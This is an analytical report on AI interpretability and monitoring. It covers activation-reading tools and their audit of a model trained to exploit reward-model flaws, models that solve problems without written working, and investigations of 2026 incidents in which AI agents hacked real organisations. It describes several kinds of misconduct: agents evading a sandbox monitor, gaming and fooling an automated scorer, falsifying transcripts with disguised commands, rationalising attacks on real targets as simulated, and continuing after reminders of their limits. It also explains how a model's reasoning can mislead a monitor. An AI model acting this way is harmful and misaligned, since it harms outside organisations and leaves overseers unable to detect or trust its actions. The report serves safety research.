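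But the original behaviour was fragile. Whether the model chose an even number depended on small details of the prompt, the size of the reward and numerical differences in the computation. The behaviour didn't seem to occur at all through Anthropic's public service. In this study, only the sensitivity to rounding resembles instability. Islam and colleagues saw rounding change the next word only when the top two candidates were almost tied. A near-tie between an odd and an even answer would explain the fragility without any unusual growth of rounding errors inside the network.

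### Auditing agents and a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested whether the explanations help an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 based on the reward-exploiting model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 flaws in reward models, and later training taught it to exploit 47 of them. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the documents said that reward models give such recipes higher scores.

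The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It won only if its report established that the target knew these flaws were documented and was exploiting them. Listing odd habits wasn't enough. Anthropic reports that agents with natural language autoencoders won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without them won less than 3% of the time. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

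In a typical successful case, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and read the explanations across the response. Some described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models, most often at the token that introduces the assistant's turn. The explanations didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, but mainly helped them connect a habit to its cause.

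The result is hard to interpret, partly because of how the experiment was scored. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from the scoring rules of the earlier automated version of the game and added a clause that credited evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued. They tuned the rules against their own judgments of 22 reports and then fixed them for every run. The added clause is defensible, but it favours the kind of evidence that their tool provides.

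The other complication is that the verbaliser began as a copy of the target model. The autoencoder's training data never mentioned the Oxford study, but the copy had already learned about it before that training. When it wrote about known biases of reward models, it may have been recalling them from its weights rather than reading them from the activation. Giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to distinguish these possibilities. The difference may not matter much to an auditor, since either route leads to the hidden motive, but it matters for the claim that the motive was present in the activations at that moment.

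Searching the training data was also a strong alternative to reading activations. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents often looked for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once, and the autoencoder gave them no further help. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse because they spent their time on it, and the autoencoder did help them. Reading activations should therefore be most useful when a fault has no obvious source in the data or when the auditor can't see the data, though an outside auditor without the data would usually not have the activations either.

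The method takes too much compute to use everywhere. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Training a verbaliser for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each explanation also describes only one layer, so the method can't show how information combines across layers and can't be used to measure whether a disturbance grows.

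### Problems solved without written working

Developers would have less need for tools that read activations if a model's written reasoning reliably contained everything that mattered. There was some reason to hope it would, because a single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a long chain of dependent steps has to go through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, called monitoring written reasoning promising but possibly fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, then found that monitoring written reasoning worked better than monitoring actions alone. It also found that frontier models were generally monitorable, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

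The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, using its actions, its outputs or any other available evidence. The definition includes activations, so a model whose text reveals less can remain monitorable if someone reads its internal state. The primer warns that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops.

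*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One is models' need to write down their reasoning. AISI asked models to answer mathematics problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. Earlier models had managed only problems estimated to take about six minutes.

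Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reasoned better without text if pretraining had made them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, though it calls its measures of both abilities imperfect proxies. The Russian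 business outlet Инк notes that in some of the study's trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor.

When a model correctly solves a hard problem without writing out its steps, the intermediate results must be somewhere in its activations. This is a clear case of hidden content, but it isn't a sign of instability. If anything, getting a long calculation right without notes suggests that the network carries information rather steadily.

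Silent mathematics isn't dangerous in itself, but another AISI experiment tested a more relevant concern, whether monitors catch less. Models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which a model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused 64% of the time, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

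Because that monitor saw only actions, the result doesn't show that the evidence was absent from the text. Reading a model's reasoning can help a monitor, but it can also mislead it. In a simulated security test that Exame describes, a newer OpenAI model missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it read the record of actions, and 51% when it also read Astra's full written reasoning. A plausible justification in the reasoning may have led the monitor to classify violations as acceptable, although OpenAI's system card gives neither an explanation nor the number of records. The monitor missed more violations even though it still had the record of actions, which is a different problem from evidence that appears only in activations.

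Researchers can sometimes show that a model's written reasoning omits a cause of its answer by comparing outputs, without reading activations. In 2025 Anthropic gave models test questions with and without a hint and selected the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame. Comparing outputs works when the auditor can guess which part of the prompt to change. The explanations of Opus 4.6's replies in Russian were useful because nobody had guessed which part to change.

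### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from the long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Lindsey instead cites the concern that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch less as models do more of their thinking internally, which would make methods that inspect activations more urgent.

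The natural language autoencoder is too slow for most of that work, so a developer who wants to check every token will still need probes or another method that takes as little compute. An auditor might use the autoencoder's explanations to discover that a model represents a grader, then train a probe for that property and run it on every token. The probe's training labels could be wrong, though, because they would come from explanations that nobody can fully verify.

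Lindsey's other main reason is that AI systems have begun to cause real incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators already know that the output was harmful, but they need to find out which internal state or part of the context led to it, and they often can't do that from the transcript alone.

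## Investigations of real incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each investigated the attacks that happened in tests they had run or commissioned. They worked mainly from transcripts, and only Anthropic has published readings of activations.

### The Hugging Face breach

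Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, agents that rarely gave up, and messages that drew other agents in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. OpenAI also reviewed written reasoning from earlier training runs and found cases where training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles by unintended means. Such attempts became more common during one run that contributed to the main model.

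Instructions also affected how often models tried to compromise systems outside the task. In preliminary experiments, when OpenAI gave models the system prompt and software it uses in its coding product, these attempts fell to less than 1% of their earlier rate.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI for six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The team relied heavily on AI agents to read this material and says they were often unreliable. It found that about 1,200 of the agents under investigation used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

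The two investigations differ on why the agents acted. OpenAI writes that they were trying to find solutions to their tasks online, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents' large body of candid reasoning didn't fully settle the question, though the two groups may have given more weight to different parts of it.

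Some agents also tried to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. They found a way to run one command while appearing to run another. METR judged about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated to be falsified in places, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true, since a log can accurately record a misleading command. OpenAI also says the agents were very explicit about these deceptions in their reasoning.

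Neither investigation seems to have examined activations. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reports that neither report contains the words "activation" or "interpretability". Henry develops probes, so he has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check whether the words appear. He also quotes METR as saying that it couldn't query the main model and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI had stopped all use of that model on 25 July, four days before METR's team arrived. It kept the weights in restricted storage, so an investigator with permission could still run the transcripts through the model and recover nearly the same activations.

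### An alert a day before the breach

OpenAI says its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running. If so, internal monitoring was not the only safeguard that could have helped.

This is plausible. Agents found the message board on 8 July, three days before the attack began, and wrote about it openly, including one that wrote, "We've found other agents!"

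The claim is weaker as evidence of how well such a monitor works in general. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it doesn't give a false-alarm rate with the claim. According to METR, the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a low false-alarm rate could have produced enough false alerts to hide the real one. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the scope of the investigation.

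Monitoring also depends on staff acting on alerts. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and blocked the routes it had found, then resumed testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, a rule that might have helped more in June than a better detector.

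The June alert is stronger evidence than the counterfactual because it happened. A tool that read neither reasoning nor activations detected the same kind of misconduct two weeks before the breach.

### What Claude Mythos 5 believed

Anthropic's incidents also occurred during hacking tests. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic disclosed three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it thought the models attacked real targets probably because they mistook them for simulated ones.

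About six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, acknowledging that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. By then it had also found a fourth case. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model's reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation.

Most of the evidence against taking that reasoning at face value came from experiments with text. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results real, while the model had clearly judged only 1% real during the incident. Part of this gap exists because the copies were asked directly, whereas the model had ignored the issue in 27% of cases. But in the other 72%, it had described real results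 as simulated.

The researchers then reran the model from the point just before it committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated route instead.

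In another experiment, researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, then counted how often it stopped. The situation they tested resembles one in which an instruction weakens over a long context.

| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic attributes the decline to momentum from the model's own recent actions. It seems unlikely that length alone diluted the model's attention enough to cause it, because a few turns add little to an already long context. The researchers didn't measure attention or activations as the reminder moved further back in the context, so they can't say what changed inside the model.

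### What the activations added

Anthropic used two tools to look for signs of doubt that didn't appear in Mythos 5's written output. One was the natural language autoencoder from Anthropic's earlier audits. The other, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word.

In 234 actions, the model explicitly wrote that the environment was simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's explanations indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The template lens found signals for words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where the model described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

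Anthropic calls these results inconclusive and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubt, which seems right. It gives no comparable autoencoder rate for an environment that was actually simulated, so it is hard to tell whether 19% is high. The word "real" is also ambiguous, since one explanation included the phrase "a real Stripe Checkout page", which could mean only that the payment page had loaded properly.

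Even a genuine hidden belief might not have affected what the model did. When researchers made Mythos 5 more likely to write that its target was real, it acted outside the test about as often as before. Steering the internal signal would test this more directly. Henry describes a similar Anthropic experiment on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in none of 100 test scenarios. When researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, misbehaviour rose to up to 8% or 9%, while steering in random directions had no such effect. Anthropic doesn't report an equivalent experiment for Mythos 5.

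The autoencoder's evidence about motives is even weaker. Researchers asked Mythos 5 about its actions and examined 2,430 answers in which it said they were harmless and its environment was simulated. In 4% of these, the autoencoder's explanations repeatedly described the model as rationalising. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may have been describing that text rather than the model's motives.

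In a second incident, an internal research model broke into an outside company's system. When asked later, it usually said that it wouldn't attack real targets, but in 210 of those answers it carried on with the task anyway. Ten of the 210 showed a stable rationalisation signal, compared with none of the answers in which the model chose to stop. If that comparison group was only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, a group that small would show no signal about half the time even if the signal were equally common in both groups.

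The basic explanation of a third incident did not require examining activations. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. In reruns, the model acted against the target about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of those actions were harmless reading. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

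Anthropic had some warning about Mythos 5 from the model's activations. In its June system card, it reported that interpretability analyses showed the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive. But the company says its pre-release audit did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe.

### When reasoning misleads a monitor

Anthropic tested existing monitors on the three transcripts. One is a classifier that judges each proposed action before it runs, and another reads the transcript afterwards, including the model's reasoning.

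| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that checks each action | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 7% | Blocked 55% |
| Monitor that reads reasoning and actions | Flagged about 1% | Flagged the incident | Flagged about 50% during the attack |

The second monitor would probably have missed the worst incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. However, it would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model hadn't identified the harm in its reasoning.

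These results limit how far OpenAI's counterfactual applies. A monitor of written reasoning can work well when an agent openly describes breaking the rules, but much less well when the agent's reasoning has led it to conclude that the rules don't apply. However, the remedy for Mythos 5 was to read the actions separately, which requires no access to activations.

### Misconfiguration and misalignment

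Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In its later assessment, the company calls the configuration error the proximate cause and says the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But it maintains that the models should have behaved well when the isolation failed.

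The design of the tests made it harder for the models to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a software fault prevented it. When researchers reran the second incident and offered the internal research model a way to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns of losing its target. As in OpenAI's case, an impossible task seems to have contributed to the attack.

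Some of the evidence for a fault in the models comes from a training experiment. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued its training with more exercises in appropriate behaviour, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for giving up. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving such exercises out a mistake, though it found no single root cause.

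AISI's incident is harder to blame on misconfiguration alone, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The attempts failed, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. In September, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic's review of the transcripts was still pending.

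### Which failures reach the record

These investigators blamed flawed tests, habits that training had reinforced, and biased reasoning, none of which involves unstable internal dynamics. Their findings don't rule out instability, because nobody measured whether small internal differences grew. The internal research model stopped its attack in the original run but in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. Random token sampling could produce that variation even in a stable network.

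These incidents are also limited evidence about output checks, because investigators found them through visible traces and can't tell from them how many other failures left none. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, but first filtered them for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. A failure without such signs wouldn't have reached Claude's review.

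Companies also control much of the evidence. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. A test for instability would also require access to the model's weights. Investigators could rerun an incident from just before the first harmful action, change the activations slightly and count how often the model acted differently.
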